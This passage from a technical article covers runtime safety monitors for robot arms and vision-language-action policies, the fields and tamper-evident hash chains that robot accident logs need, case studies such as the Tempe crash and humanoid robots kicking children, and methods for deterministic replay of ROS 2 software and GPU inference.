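If the certificate is valid, each bet is at best fair, and no betting strategy can be expected to make M grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M reaches 1/α at any point in the run is then at most α, however often the monitor checks. For an accepted false-alarm rate of α = 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm at M = 10. If M grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, it is 9.8 after 24 steps and 10.8 after 25, so the alarm comes at step 25.

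The betting strategy does not affect this limit, but it greatly affects detection. The simplest strategy always bets 1/B, which makes M equal to the current B divided by its starting value. An alarm at α = 0.1 then requires B to rise tenfold. If B starts at 0.2, it must reach 2, and the robot may have left the safe set long before then. Cao and colleagues' adaptive strategy raises the bet when B has risen steadily over recent steps and bets nothing when B has had a net fall. They tested both strategies on two small simulated systems with invalid certificates, at α = 0.05, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. The adaptive strategy's alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the simple one. With valid certificates, both strategies stayed within their stated limits.

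### The test with a vision-language-action model

Cao and colleagues also monitored the VLA π0.5 in simulation while it opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They tested three faults in 30 runs each: rotating the policy's commands, making the motors ignore small commands, and pushing the robot's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

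| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Left the box without stop | Left the box with stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| All 180 runs | 137 | 83 | 19 |

Evaluating the barrier and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average. The stop reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10, a small loss because the faults had already ruined most runs.

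Most of the remaining exits were too fast for the monitor. They occurred mainly in the drawer task under the 25-newton push and in the bowl task with commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, where the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds at 20 steps a second. A written limit on the hand's position could brake the arm as it approached the edge of the box, without first accumulating evidence.

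The good results also depend on an early-alarm setting that weakens the guarantee. The threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 over 300 steps. With a factor of 1.1 per step, this brings the alarm forward from step 25 to step 15, but it also raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to 0.1 × e^(299/300), or about 27%. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with other thresholds.

| Alarm threshold during the run | Limit on false alarms | Left the box with stop |
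|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |

These percentages are upper limits. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm under any setting, but 30 runs are only enough to rule out false-alarm rates above about 10%.

The limit also applies to each run separately, so with 200 deliveries a day, even the 10% setting allows an average of 20 false alarms daily. If operators need a limit for all the runs together, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the error rate among them. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a day at 10%, α would have to be 0.0005 per run and the threshold 2,000. A steady factor of 1.1 would then take 80 steps to trigger an alarm, more than three times as many as with the 10% setting for each run.

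An alarm means that B has risen more than a valid certificate would plausibly allow, not that the robot is about to leave the safe set. In at least 54 of the 137 runs with an alarm, the arm would have stayed in the box without being stopped. The absence of an alarm does not show that the certificate is valid, either. For example, a function that equals 0.5 everywhere inside the safe set is useless as a certificate, but it gives no evidence of a fault until the robot has left.

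An investigator who has the network's weights and the recorded states can recompute every value of B, every bet and the time of the alarm. The threshold needs no calibration runs because its error rate follows from the mathematics. B's usefulness as a measure of danger does depend on data. Cao and colleagues trained each barrier on 20 normal runs and 120 artificial unsafe states. Each barrier's input was 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, and a real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras.

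### Repairing a certificate after a violation

Runs that reveal a faulty certificate can also help to correct it. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) use these runs to retrain both the policy and its certificate. They assume the robot's dynamics are unknown but not random, so one clear violation is enough to show the certificate is wrong.

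Their barrier function has the same orientation as h, with positive values in the safe region. The monitor checks that B is not negative and that it doesn't fall too fast. It estimates the rate of change from two readings and reports a violation if

(B_next − B_now) / (time between readings) + B_now < 0

In the example of the arm near the cupboard door, B is the arm's distance from the door minus 0.10 m. If the arm moves from 0.30 to 0.24 m in 0.1 seconds, B falls from 0.20 to 0.14, a rate of −0.6 per second. Adding the starting value of B gives −0.6 + 0.20 = −0.40, so the arm breaks the certificate's condition while it is still 24 cm from the door. A simple collision test would not detect a problem yet. The check needs the second reading to estimate the rate, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the readings get closer together. Yu and colleagues also propose a monitor that estimates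 the time left before a violation and warns when that time is too short.

The states that trigger warnings become new training data. The monitor then checks the retrained policy and certificate, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues report higher safety rates on two simulated control tasks. They acknowledge that without a model of the dynamics, they cannot guarantee that the certificate is correct in every state, so errors may remain after the monitor stops finding them.

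Cao and colleagues used a simpler method to repair the VLA's commands. After three further runs with each fault, they estimated how the faulty robot's hand responded to commands and adjusted later commands to compensate. Only 1 of the 180 faulty runs then left the box, and the number of completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. The correction is a linear formula, which suits rotated commands and constant pushes particularly well, so the result may not extend to a policy that misunderstands the scene.

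Each repair creates a new version of the safety condition, so operators need to keep the old certificate, the runs that revealed its fault, and the retrained certificate. Otherwise, nobody can later establish which condition the robot was using. An investigator can run the retrained certificate on the old violations to confirm that it handles them, but this gives little evidence about states that the monitor has never encountered.

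### The form of a safety condition without its guarantee

*TAIL-Safe* illustrates how a learned score can resemble a barrier condition without providing one. In this system, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, train a function Q to judge whether a policy's proposed action will lead to success. It builds on three scores, which measure whether the target object is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper could grasp it well. A small network combines them into one number h, and Q predicts the lowest value that h will reach during the rest of the run. (Later values count slightly less.)

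In TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum treat all state-action pairs with Q ≥ 0 as the safe set. If Q is negative, the system adjusts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. The idea comes from Nagumo's theorem. Under this theorem, a system stays inside a set if its motion at the boundary never points outwards. Applying the theorem requires a model of how the robot will move. TAIL-Safe has no such model, so it uses the slope of Q instead. Ahmed and Begum acknowledge this difference and call the result an empirical safe set, without claiming that the robot will provably stay inside it.

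TAIL-Safe was trained for each of two tasks on about 500 runs in a visual replica of the workspace. Objects were then moved by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 30 degrees. On a real arm, success rose from 20–25% without TAIL-Safe to 100% with it, over 50 runs per task and condition. Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%. The 25% figure must be approximate or wrong, because a quarter of 50 runs is not a whole number.

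Q becomes unreliable outside the range of its training data. Ahmed and Begum also found that their replica had predicted success for 8% of real grasp failures. An action counts as "safe" here if the robot will probably pick up a piece of candy, so the system could approve an action that brings the arm too close to a person.

An investigator can recompute Q and each change to the action, but has to rely on the training runs for the claim that Q = 0 marks a real boundary. A positive Q predicts that h will stay above zero for the rest of the run, so if the recorded h later becomes negative without any disturbance to the robot, the prediction was wrong. TAIL-Safe can also choose a new direction of motion, which gives it more authority than a signal that can only slow or stop the arm. The corrected action should therefore be checked against written distance and speed limits before the arm executes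 it.

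## What must a robot's log contain, and how can it be trusted?

An investigator can recompute a monitor's verdict only if the robot recorded everything that went into it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical accident without such a record. An elderly woman has a care robot that should call for help if she falls, but a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders aimlessly. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm. They depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out, and even the manufacturer may be unable to.

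Outsiders can use a log to answer such questions if it has the right fields and they have good reason to believe it is complete and unaltered.

### From an investigator's questions to the fields

In one run, the tea monitor subtracts an error margin of 0.10 m from every distance and reports a violation at t = 0.4 s.

To check that verdict, an investigator needs the exact text of the rule, its thresholds and its version. The log must also show whether the monitor counted readings or used time stamps, because this can change the verdict in a close case. The rule's file should include the walking speed and braking rate used to set the thresholds.

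The investigator also needs each value the monitor read, its source, and the time the sensor took the measurement. The time the value arrived is not enough, because if a busy computer takes 0.1 seconds to turn an image into a distance, a person walking at 1.6 m/s will have moved 16 cm by then. For an estimated distance, the log should also record the versions of the perception network and of the calibration file that supplied the margin.

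The log must record each verdict with its robustness and the time it refers to, since the verdict issued at 0.4 s concerns the person's position at 0.1 s. It must also record the proposed action, the command sent to the motors, and the motion that the sensors then measured, because a command to brake doesn't show whether the brakes worked.

A robot may not be acting on its own when an accident happens, so its log must include its operating mode and every command from a person. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, cited in Winfield and Winkle's paper, found that only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation. Many happened while people were dealing with a fault.

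Finally, the monitor has to log data on its own operation, including how long each cycle took and whether any readings were missing. It should write a record at every cycle, even when the arm is far from anyone. If it wrote only when it detected a violation, an empty log could mean either that no violations occurred or that the monitor had crashed.

The record for t = 0.4 s might then look like this. The version numbers and shortened codes are invented.

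| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 5; 0.400 s |
| Rule | tea rule, version 3; counts readings; file code 9c41… |
| Thresholds | 0.5 m; 0.25 m/s; 0.3 s |
| Current distance | 0.43 m; camera network version 12; measured at 0.400 s |
| Error margin | 0.10 m; calibration file version 4 |
| Current speed | 0.31 m/s; joint sensors; measured at 0.400 s |
| Instant judged | 0.100 s; distance 0.58 m, or 0.48 m after the margin |
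| Speeds since that instant | 0.60, 0.55, 0.42, 0.31 m/s |
| Verdict | violated; robustness −0.02 |
| Policy's proposal | slow to 0.22 m/s; policy version 27 |
| Command sent | backup controller: brake at 2 m/s² |
| Mode and operator | automatic; no operator command in this run |
| Monitor's health | cycle took 0.6 ms; no missing readings |
| Code of the previous record | a19c… |

An investigator can check this verdict by hand. The distance after the margin is 0.02 m below the threshold, and the lowest of the four speeds is 0.06 m/s above the limit. The robustness is the larger of −0.02 and −0.06, which matches the recorded −0.02. If the arm braked at once, record 6 should show a speed of about 0.11 m/s. The proposal also shows that the policy was about to comply, but one reading too late.

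No list of fields will be complete, however. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase. An hour later the vase is broken, and the robot's log contains only the times when its bumper touched something. Contacts with the walls are normally about 30 seconds apart, or 5 seconds when the robot is turning. A contact after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something else, perhaps the vase or a cat that then knocked the vase over. The robot's position every five seconds might have shown which, but nobody had thought to record it. Kacianka and his co-authors therefore want logs to have a standard format that engineers can extend later.

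### The ethical black box

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a robot equivalent of the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

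Version 0.1 of the draft standard defines three types of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored records and their dates. The third contains operating data, with fields for the position demanded of each motor and the position it reached, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, and a numbered decision with an optional reason.

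In a sample record for a small wheeled robot, six of the eight infrared sensors read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision is code 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected", and the robot turns left. The readings are consistent with an obstacle on the right, but an outsider could not recompute the decision, because the record lacks the threshold at which a reading counts as an obstacle and the version of the rule. Manufacturers could put both in a field that the draft leaves free for their own use.

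The draft also requires an operating record to contain only its size, date, time and checksum, and the robot's own clock time. Data on sensors, motors and decisions is optional, so a recorder could comply and still be useless to an investigator.

The draft's default recording rate is too slow for a moving arm. It suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds or less often. At 0.6 m/s, the arm with the tea travels 1.2 m in 2 seconds. The whole approach in the seven-reading trace takes 0.6 seconds, so a log kept at the default rate would probably contain no reading from it. The draft allows faster recording, which a manufacturer would need to use.

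### A black box for ROS robots

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues built a recorder for ROPOD, a project on robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, and describe it in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022). Their prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, that stores data on a memory card. The design includes a separate power supply, so the recorder could keep running after a stop that cuts power to the robot.

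The recorder's configuration file lists its data sources, which include ROS topics, the network that connects the motors, and messages between robots. For each source, a filter converts the data into a common format and adds a time stamp, using the original stamp if there is one and the recorder's clock otherwise. The filter also splits compound messages into plain named values such as "position_x", which makes the log easier to search. To move the recorder to another robot, engineers mainly need to edit the configuration file and write filters for any new kinds of data.

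The filters can also skip a reading that differs only slightly from the last one. This saves space but can change a recomputed verdict. Suppose the monitor applies the original tea rule, without the error margin, to the seven-reading trace, and the recorder skips speed changes of less than 0.10 m/s. The recorder stores 0.42 m/s at 0.3 s and 0.31 m/s at 0.4 s, but skips 0.22 m/s at 0.5 s because the drop is only 0.09 m/s. An investigator who assumes that the speed stayed at 0.31 m/s would find that the arm missed its deadline and would compute a robustness of −0.04. The monitor on the robot had correctly passed the run with a robustness of 0.03. The recorder should therefore store every value the monitor used and apply such filters only to other data.

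### How much to keep

A record like the one for t = 0.4 s takes roughly 500 bytes if the rule and calibration files are stored once and each record contains only their version and code. At ten records a second, an eight-hour day produces 288,000 records, or 144 MB. Three cameras recording at 5 megabits a second each produce 54 GB of video in the same time. A 32 GB memory card would hold the monitor's records for about 220 eight-hour days, or less than five hours of the video.

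This difference favours explicit monitors, because an investigator can recheck their verdicts from the small records alone. To recompute the score of a detector that reads images, the investigator needs the images and the detector's weights, and even then an exact re-run can be difficult. The images are harder to store because they accumulate all day, while operators store the weights only once per version.

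Operators can reduce the volume by saving video only around important events. The robot keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory, which takes about 56 MB for three cameras. When the monitor raises an alarm, the recorder saves those 30 seconds and the next 10, for a total of 75 MB. With twenty alarms a day, the video would take 1.5 GB instead of 54 GB.

But if the monitor triggers the recording and the camera network fails to detect a person whom the arm then hits, the video that would reveal the error isn't saved. The recorder therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the monitor, such as an unexpected force on the arm, an emergency stop or a button that anyone can press after a near miss. Operators could also save a random 1% of ordinary video, about 540 MB a day, to estimate how often the network fails to detect people.

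When its storage is full, the ethical black box overwrites its oldest record with the newest. This keeps the recorder running, but a robot that goes back to work after an accident gradually erases the evidence. The recorder should lock the records around an event until someone has copied them. In the ROPOD design, robots copy their data to a central server when they return to the charging station. If an injury is disputed, old records can matter long after the event, regardless of how long the law requires them to be kept.

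A kitchen robot's log also intrudes on the residents' privacy. Video shows their faces and habits, sound clips record their conversations, and even distances and times reveal when somebody is at home. Blurring the faces before storage would protect the residents, but an investigator could then no longer re-run the person detector on the images it originally received. It may be better to encrypt the original images, keep only those recorded around the time of an event, and delete them on a fixed schedule unless an investigation needs them. The small records can stay longer because they contain no pictures.

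### Missing and altered records

Kacianka and his co-authors set three requirements for recordings used to assign responsibility. A recording is sound if everything in it happened, complete if it contains everything it should, and tamper-proof if nobody can change it afterwards. They also require logging to be efficient enough not to interfere with the system's normal use.

A counter is the easiest way to check that a log is complete. The monitor numbers each record before sending it to the recorder. If the log goes from record 5 to record 7, record 6 was lost or somebody removed it. The monitor has to assign the numbers because, if the recorder did, a record lost on the way would leave no gap.

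A counter does not reveal an edit inside a record. For this, engineers can use a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a code of 32 bytes. Changing a single digit in the data changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code. In a hash chain, the code h of each record also depends on the code of the one before it:

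h_n = H(record n, h_{n−1})

For the arm with the tea, the steps are:

1. The recorder computes the code of record 4, a19c…, and writes it into record 5.
2. It computes the code of record 5, including a19c…, and gets 5e07…
3. It writes 5e07… into record 6 and continues in the same way.

Suppose an operator later changes the speed in record 5 from 0.31 to 0.25 m/s, so that the arm seems to have slowed in time. The code of record 5 is then no longer 5e07… and doesn't match the one in record 6. To hide the edit, the operator would have to recompute every later code too.

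However, anyone with full access to the log can do that. An ordinary computer can recompute the codes for a whole day in seconds, and the altered chain is consistent. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the operator removes record 5 and everything after it, records 1 to 4 still form a valid chain. The counter doesn't reveal the deletion, because it stops at 4, as it would if the robot had lost power.

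The remedy is to store the latest code somewhere the operator cannot change it. If the robot sends its current code to an independent party every minute, that party receives 480 codes in eight hours, about 15 kB. The party cannot learn from the codes what happened in the kitchen. An investigator can compare the codes with the log and detect any edit or deletion of records made before the last stored code. Later records can still be changed without detection, so the robot should also send a code immediately after each violation.

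Hash codes can protect the images too. The recorder stores each image's hash code in the small record, so an investigator can later confirm that an image is the one the robot stored. The chain of small records remains valid even if operators delete an image for privacy.

The ethical black box draft specifies a checksum for each record but leaves the choice of function open, except that it should be 64-bit and non-cryptographic. However, the checksum field has only eight hexadecimal characters, enough for 32 bits. Such a checksum detects accidental damage but does not stop anyone from editing a record and computing a new checksum. Because no checksum depends on the previous record, removing a record leaves the others valid.

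### Who holds the keys

An independent party that receives a code also needs to know which robot sent it. The recorder can prove this with a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to produce one. A simpler method uses one secret key for both signing and checking, but then anyone who can check a log could also forge one.

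The private key should be generated inside a chip that never releases it. A manufacturer that keeps a copy of the key can sign a false log that looks genuine, and so can an operator who has the key. After an injury, both may have reasons to want a different record. An insurer or a public authority could store the codes instead, if it has no stake in the result.

Encryption needs different keys, which determine who can read the log. If only the manufacturer can decrypt it, the injured person again depends on the manufacturer's goodwill. Two parties could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither can read the household's video alone. They would need a procedure for giving an investigator access, and a backup in case one of them goes out of business.

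### Clocks that disagree

The distance and the speed may come from computers with different clocks. If the arm's clock is 0.1 seconds behind the camera's, the speed of 0.22 m/s that the arm reached at 0.5 s will appear in the log at 0.4 s. The violation at 0.4 s would then look like a pass by 0.03, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the arm had met its deadline.

Computers can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The monitor's computer sends a request at time t₁ on its own clock. The arm's computer receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, both on the arm's clock. The reply arrives at t₄ on the monitor's clock. If the messages take equally long in both directions, the arm's clock differs from the monitor's by

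((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

With times of 10.000, 9.904, 9.905 and 10.009 seconds, the result is −0.100, so the arm's clock is 0.1 seconds behind. The messages spent a total of 8 milliseconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 4 milliseconds, however unevenly that time was split between the two directions. The log should contain both the measured difference and the original, unaltered time stamps so that an investigator can repeat the correction.

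For this reason, each operating record in the ethical black box draft has two times, one from the robot's clock and one from the recorder's. The draft's sample log shows why record numbers also matter. A "Run" command appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its time stamp is 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt" command's. This is presumably a copying mistake, but in a real log an investigator would have to decide whether the robot received the command to move eleven seconds earlier than the record's position suggests.

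### Records that were false from the start

Hash chains and signatures protect a record only after the recorder has received it. If the camera network misses the person behind the refrigerator door, the recorder stores the wrong distance. The same can happen if an attacker changes the software that produces the readings. In both cases, every code and signature in the log will be valid even though the readings are wrong.

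A recorder that reads the sensors directly is less likely to record false values than one that receives them from the policy's computer. It should also store readings from any second sensor that measures the same distance, since a disagreement between the two may be the only sign in the log that one was wrong.

Kacianka and his co-authors also recommend evidence from outside the system, such as a witness or a surveillance camera. A witness may lie and someone may tamper with the video, but these sources can capture events that the robot's designers did not expect, and a fault in the robot's software does not affect them. Kacianka and his co-authors accept that even with all this evidence, the best answer may sometimes be that nobody knows.

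### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The inquiry by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is one of the best-known investigations of a machine's recorded data, and Winfield and colleagues mention it as an example of a high-profile national investigation.

The vehicle's data allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the history of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting on such an emergency, so that it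 would not brake for false alarms, and by then it was too late to avoid the collision.

The recorded detections, classifications and delay showed where in the process the car lost time, whereas the final command alone would have shown only that it braked too late. For the kitchen robot, this supports recording the perception network's intermediate results and any reason for holding back a response, as well as the distance and the verdict.

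Vehicle data showed what the system did, but investigators needed video from inside the car to learn why the safety operator failed to intervene. The video showed where she had been looking. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

### Humanoids that struck bystanders

Public reports about several humanoid robots show how little anyone can establish without such data. In June 2026, a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes the kick as part of a choreographed routine, but reports that the exact reason for the contact was unclear and that the manufacturer had not commented publicly.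 In March, a robot believed to be the same model struck a boy in the face at a dance demonstration in Shaanxi. NDTV reports that the robot continued its programmed routine while its handlers pulled it away.

Video shows the blow but not what caused it. Kacianka and his co-authors discuss a similar case, in which a drone enters forbidden airspace and the pilot, an attacker or a technical fault could be responsible. For a humanoid, a log of commands, planned movements and measured joint positions could be used to tell the main explanations apart.

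| Explanation | Expected entries in the log |
|---|---|
| The operator triggered a kick too close to someone | an operator command just before the kick; the leg follows its planned path |
| A stored routine ran on as someone came too close | no new command; the leg follows its planned path |
| The controller lost control of the movement | the leg departs from its planned path |
| Someone else took control | a command from an unknown sender |

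If a learned policy chose the movement, the log would also need the policy's version and its proposed action. A robot can be remote-controlled and autonomous at the same time. For example, a person may press a button for "kick" while a learned controller works out how to move the joints and keep the robot upright.

In one case, the people involved agree that an operator was controlling the robot. In November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026), a staff member was controlling it remotely, and the museum said this person had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The operating company confirmed that Unitree made the robot, according to China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

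The girl's mother based her account on the museum's surveillance video. According to *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), the video showed the robot take two steps forward, lift its leg and turn while her daughter stood still. The video cannot show which commands the operator gave. With a log, investigators could tell whether the operator chose the kick or pressed the wrong button, which matters for deciding whether to retrain the staff or redesign the remote control.

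A robot's log would not have answered all the family's questions. They repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications and training, and 中国新闻周刊 reports that nobody provided any. The museum had described the operator as still in a training and rehearsal phase. Accounts of the occasion also differed. The mother said the kindergarten had taken the children to watch a robot performance, whereas local authorities said the robot was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported the authorities' version in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), together with the news that the family had accepted a settlement, more than nine months after the injury.

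The log also needs entries for the link between operator and robot. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a robot that knocked the remote control out of its operator's hands. He retrieved it and regained control, and nobody was hurt. Neither the authorities nor the developers have announced a cause. A log of every command and of a regular signal from the remote control would show whether the robot was still receiving instructions when it kicked and what it did while nobody was holding the controls.

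## Can a robot's decision be replayed exactly?

An investigator with a complete log can reproduce an explicit monitor's verdict to the last digit. Replaying a learned policy usually reproduces its actions only approximately, and a whole run, including the moving objects and people, almost never repeats exactly.

### Three kinds of replay

Suppose the tea scalds someone just after the monitor reports the violation at 0.4 s. An investigator could replay the monitor's verdict, the policy or the whole scene.

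Verdict replay recomputes the monitor's result from the logged distances and speeds. If the result matches the recorded robustness of −0.02, the monitor applied its rule correctly, even if the logged values were wrong.

Policy replay feeds the logged camera images and joint readings to the archived policy and compares its output with the logged proposal, which was 0.22 m/s at 0.4 s. A match supports the operators' claim that version 27 of the policy was running and that nobody altered the proposal afterwards. The investigator can rerun the camera network in the same way to check that the image led to a distance of 0.58 m. But every image comes from the log, so the replayed actions cannot affect the policy's later inputs, and policy replay cannot show how the run would have continued if the arm had moved differently.

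Simulation replay rebuilds the arm, the kitchen and the person in a simulator, changes one thing and runs the whole system again. Only this kind of replay can show what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether the tea would have stayed in the cup if the arm had started braking at 0.91 m. The accuracy of the result is limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

### The order of events

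A replay can go wrong before any neural network is involved, because robot software doesn't always process the same messages in the same order. In ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, each program (or node) consists of callbacks, which are functions that run when a timer fires or a message arrives. If two messages arrive at almost the same time, ROS 2 usually processes the earlier one first, so a small change in timing during replay can reverse their order.

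*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with four nodes arranged in a diamond. Every 100 milliseconds, node A sends one message to B and another to C. B and C each work for a random time of up to 10 milliseconds, then send their results to D, which has a separate callback for each. In ordinary ROS 2, D processed B's result first in 49.0% of executions.

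The order in which messages arrive can change the verdict, even when the sensors measure the same values. Suppose B supplies the distance, C supplies the speed, and D is the monitor with the original tea rule. D checks the rule whenever a new distance arrives. At 0.5 s in the seven-reading trace, the arm has just slowed from 0.31 to 0.22 m/s. If the speed message arrives first, the monitor passes the run with a margin of 0.03. If the distance arrives first, the monitor still uses the old speed of 0.31 m/s and reports a violation of −0.04.

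Teper and colleagues cite a similar danger that an earlier study found in Autoware.Auto, a self-driving system built on ROS 2. A car that should stop and then reverse may process the reverse command first and try to reverse at high speed.

Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating concurrent programs, removes this uncertainty with logical time. Each event carries a tag (t, m), where t is a logical time stamp and m is a counter that orders events with the same time stamp. In the diamond, every connection adds 1 millisecond of logical time, so the results from B and C both reach D with the time stamp t + 2 ms, however long the two nodes took. The program also specifies which of D's callbacks runs first in a tie. With this setup, D processed B's result first every time.

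### Three ways to fix the order

Three research groups published methods in 2026 for making existing ROS 2 software run in a repeatable order.

*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann et al., 2026) loads all the nodes into one process and runs their callbacks one at a time. A simulated clock moves forward only when no callback is waiting. The test used nodes whose stored values depend on the order and timing of every callback, and each callback paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. After 100 runs on each of six processor models, all 600 sets of final values were identical.

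The second test, which is closer to an investigator's task, replayed recorded laser scans from a car through a program that estimates the car's movement. In ordinary ROS 2, the size of its error varied from run to run on some processors, and on the slowest one the program lost track of the car's position. With RSLCPP, every run on every processor gave the same result.

Teper and colleagues wrote a tool that reads a ROS 2 application's source code and generates a Lingua Franca program to call the application's unmodified callbacks. They tried it on a 24-node benchmark modelled on self-driving software. The benchmark's planning node receives six kinds of message, which form 15 pairs. Over 20 runs in ordinary ROS 2, how often one message came before the other shifted by more than ten percentage points in 12 pairs, and the usual order reversed in three of these. No pair changed its order under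 Lingua Franca.

A fixed schedule can make a robot respond later on average. After start-up in the same benchmark, the average delay from laser scan to control command ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across runs of ordinary ROS 2, depending on how two timers lined up. Under Lingua Franca it was always about 101 milliseconds. The arm with the tea would travel 6 cm in that time. However, the longest delay after start-up was about 102 milliseconds in both systems, and a stopping distance has to allow for the longest delay.

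*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, Uppsala University, 2026) fixes the times when callbacks read and write. If a person detector always publishes 25 milliseconds after it reads an image, the planner gets the result at the same moment whether the computation took 10 milliseconds or 20. A callback with nothing to report sends an empty record, so the schedule never depends on what the callbacks compute. Huang and colleagues prove that the application then has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. Their simulator also uses many processor cores at once, which would help anyone with many logs to replay. It simulated ten seconds of a 64-vehicle fleet in 1.0 second on 256 cores, compared with 228 seconds when it ran one callback at a time.

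| | RSLCPP | Conversion to Lingua Franca | Fixed read and write instants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | simulation and replay, in one process | simulation or live system, on one or more machines | simulation and replay, on many cores |
| Basis for the guarantee | tests | rules of the language, plus tests | mathematical proof |
| What it excludes | messages from outside the process; callbacks that wait for a reply; endless message loops without a delay | several publishers on one topic; callbacks that wait for a reply; nodes or connections that change during a run | several publishers in one node on the same topic; nodes or connections that change during a run |
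| What the user must do | recompile the nodes | supply the source code | supply the delays |

All three can produce a repeatable replay, but it may still differ from the original run. If the kitchen robot used ordinary ROS 2, a replay might process the speed first every time, even though the distance arrived first on the day of the accident. Operators can avoid this by running the robot itself on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, they need to log the order in which the callbacks started, as Teper and colleagues did with a standard ROS 2 tracing tool in their experiments. For verdict replay, logging the values the monitor used at each check is enough.

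### Rounding on graphics processors

The proof by Huang and colleagues assumes that each callback always gives the same output for the same input. A neural network on a graphics processor (GPU) can break this assumption, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

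A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads and combines their partial sums. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, explain that one common method adds each partial sum as soon as its thread finishes. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can change between two runs on the same chip. When the researchers shuffled a million random numbers, the sum changed by less than a trillionth. The differences can be larger in neural networks, which perform many such sums in succession, often in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant digits.

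The same model can also produce different outputs on different types of GPU. According to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, software libraries choose a different multiplication routine for each type, with its own order of summation, and some of the circuits round in undocumented ways. They ran three language models on four sets of questions, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) to remove deliberate randomness. Across three types of GPU, between 31 and 100% of the problems in each set produced different text on at least two types. A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied, but all the later text then builds on that token.

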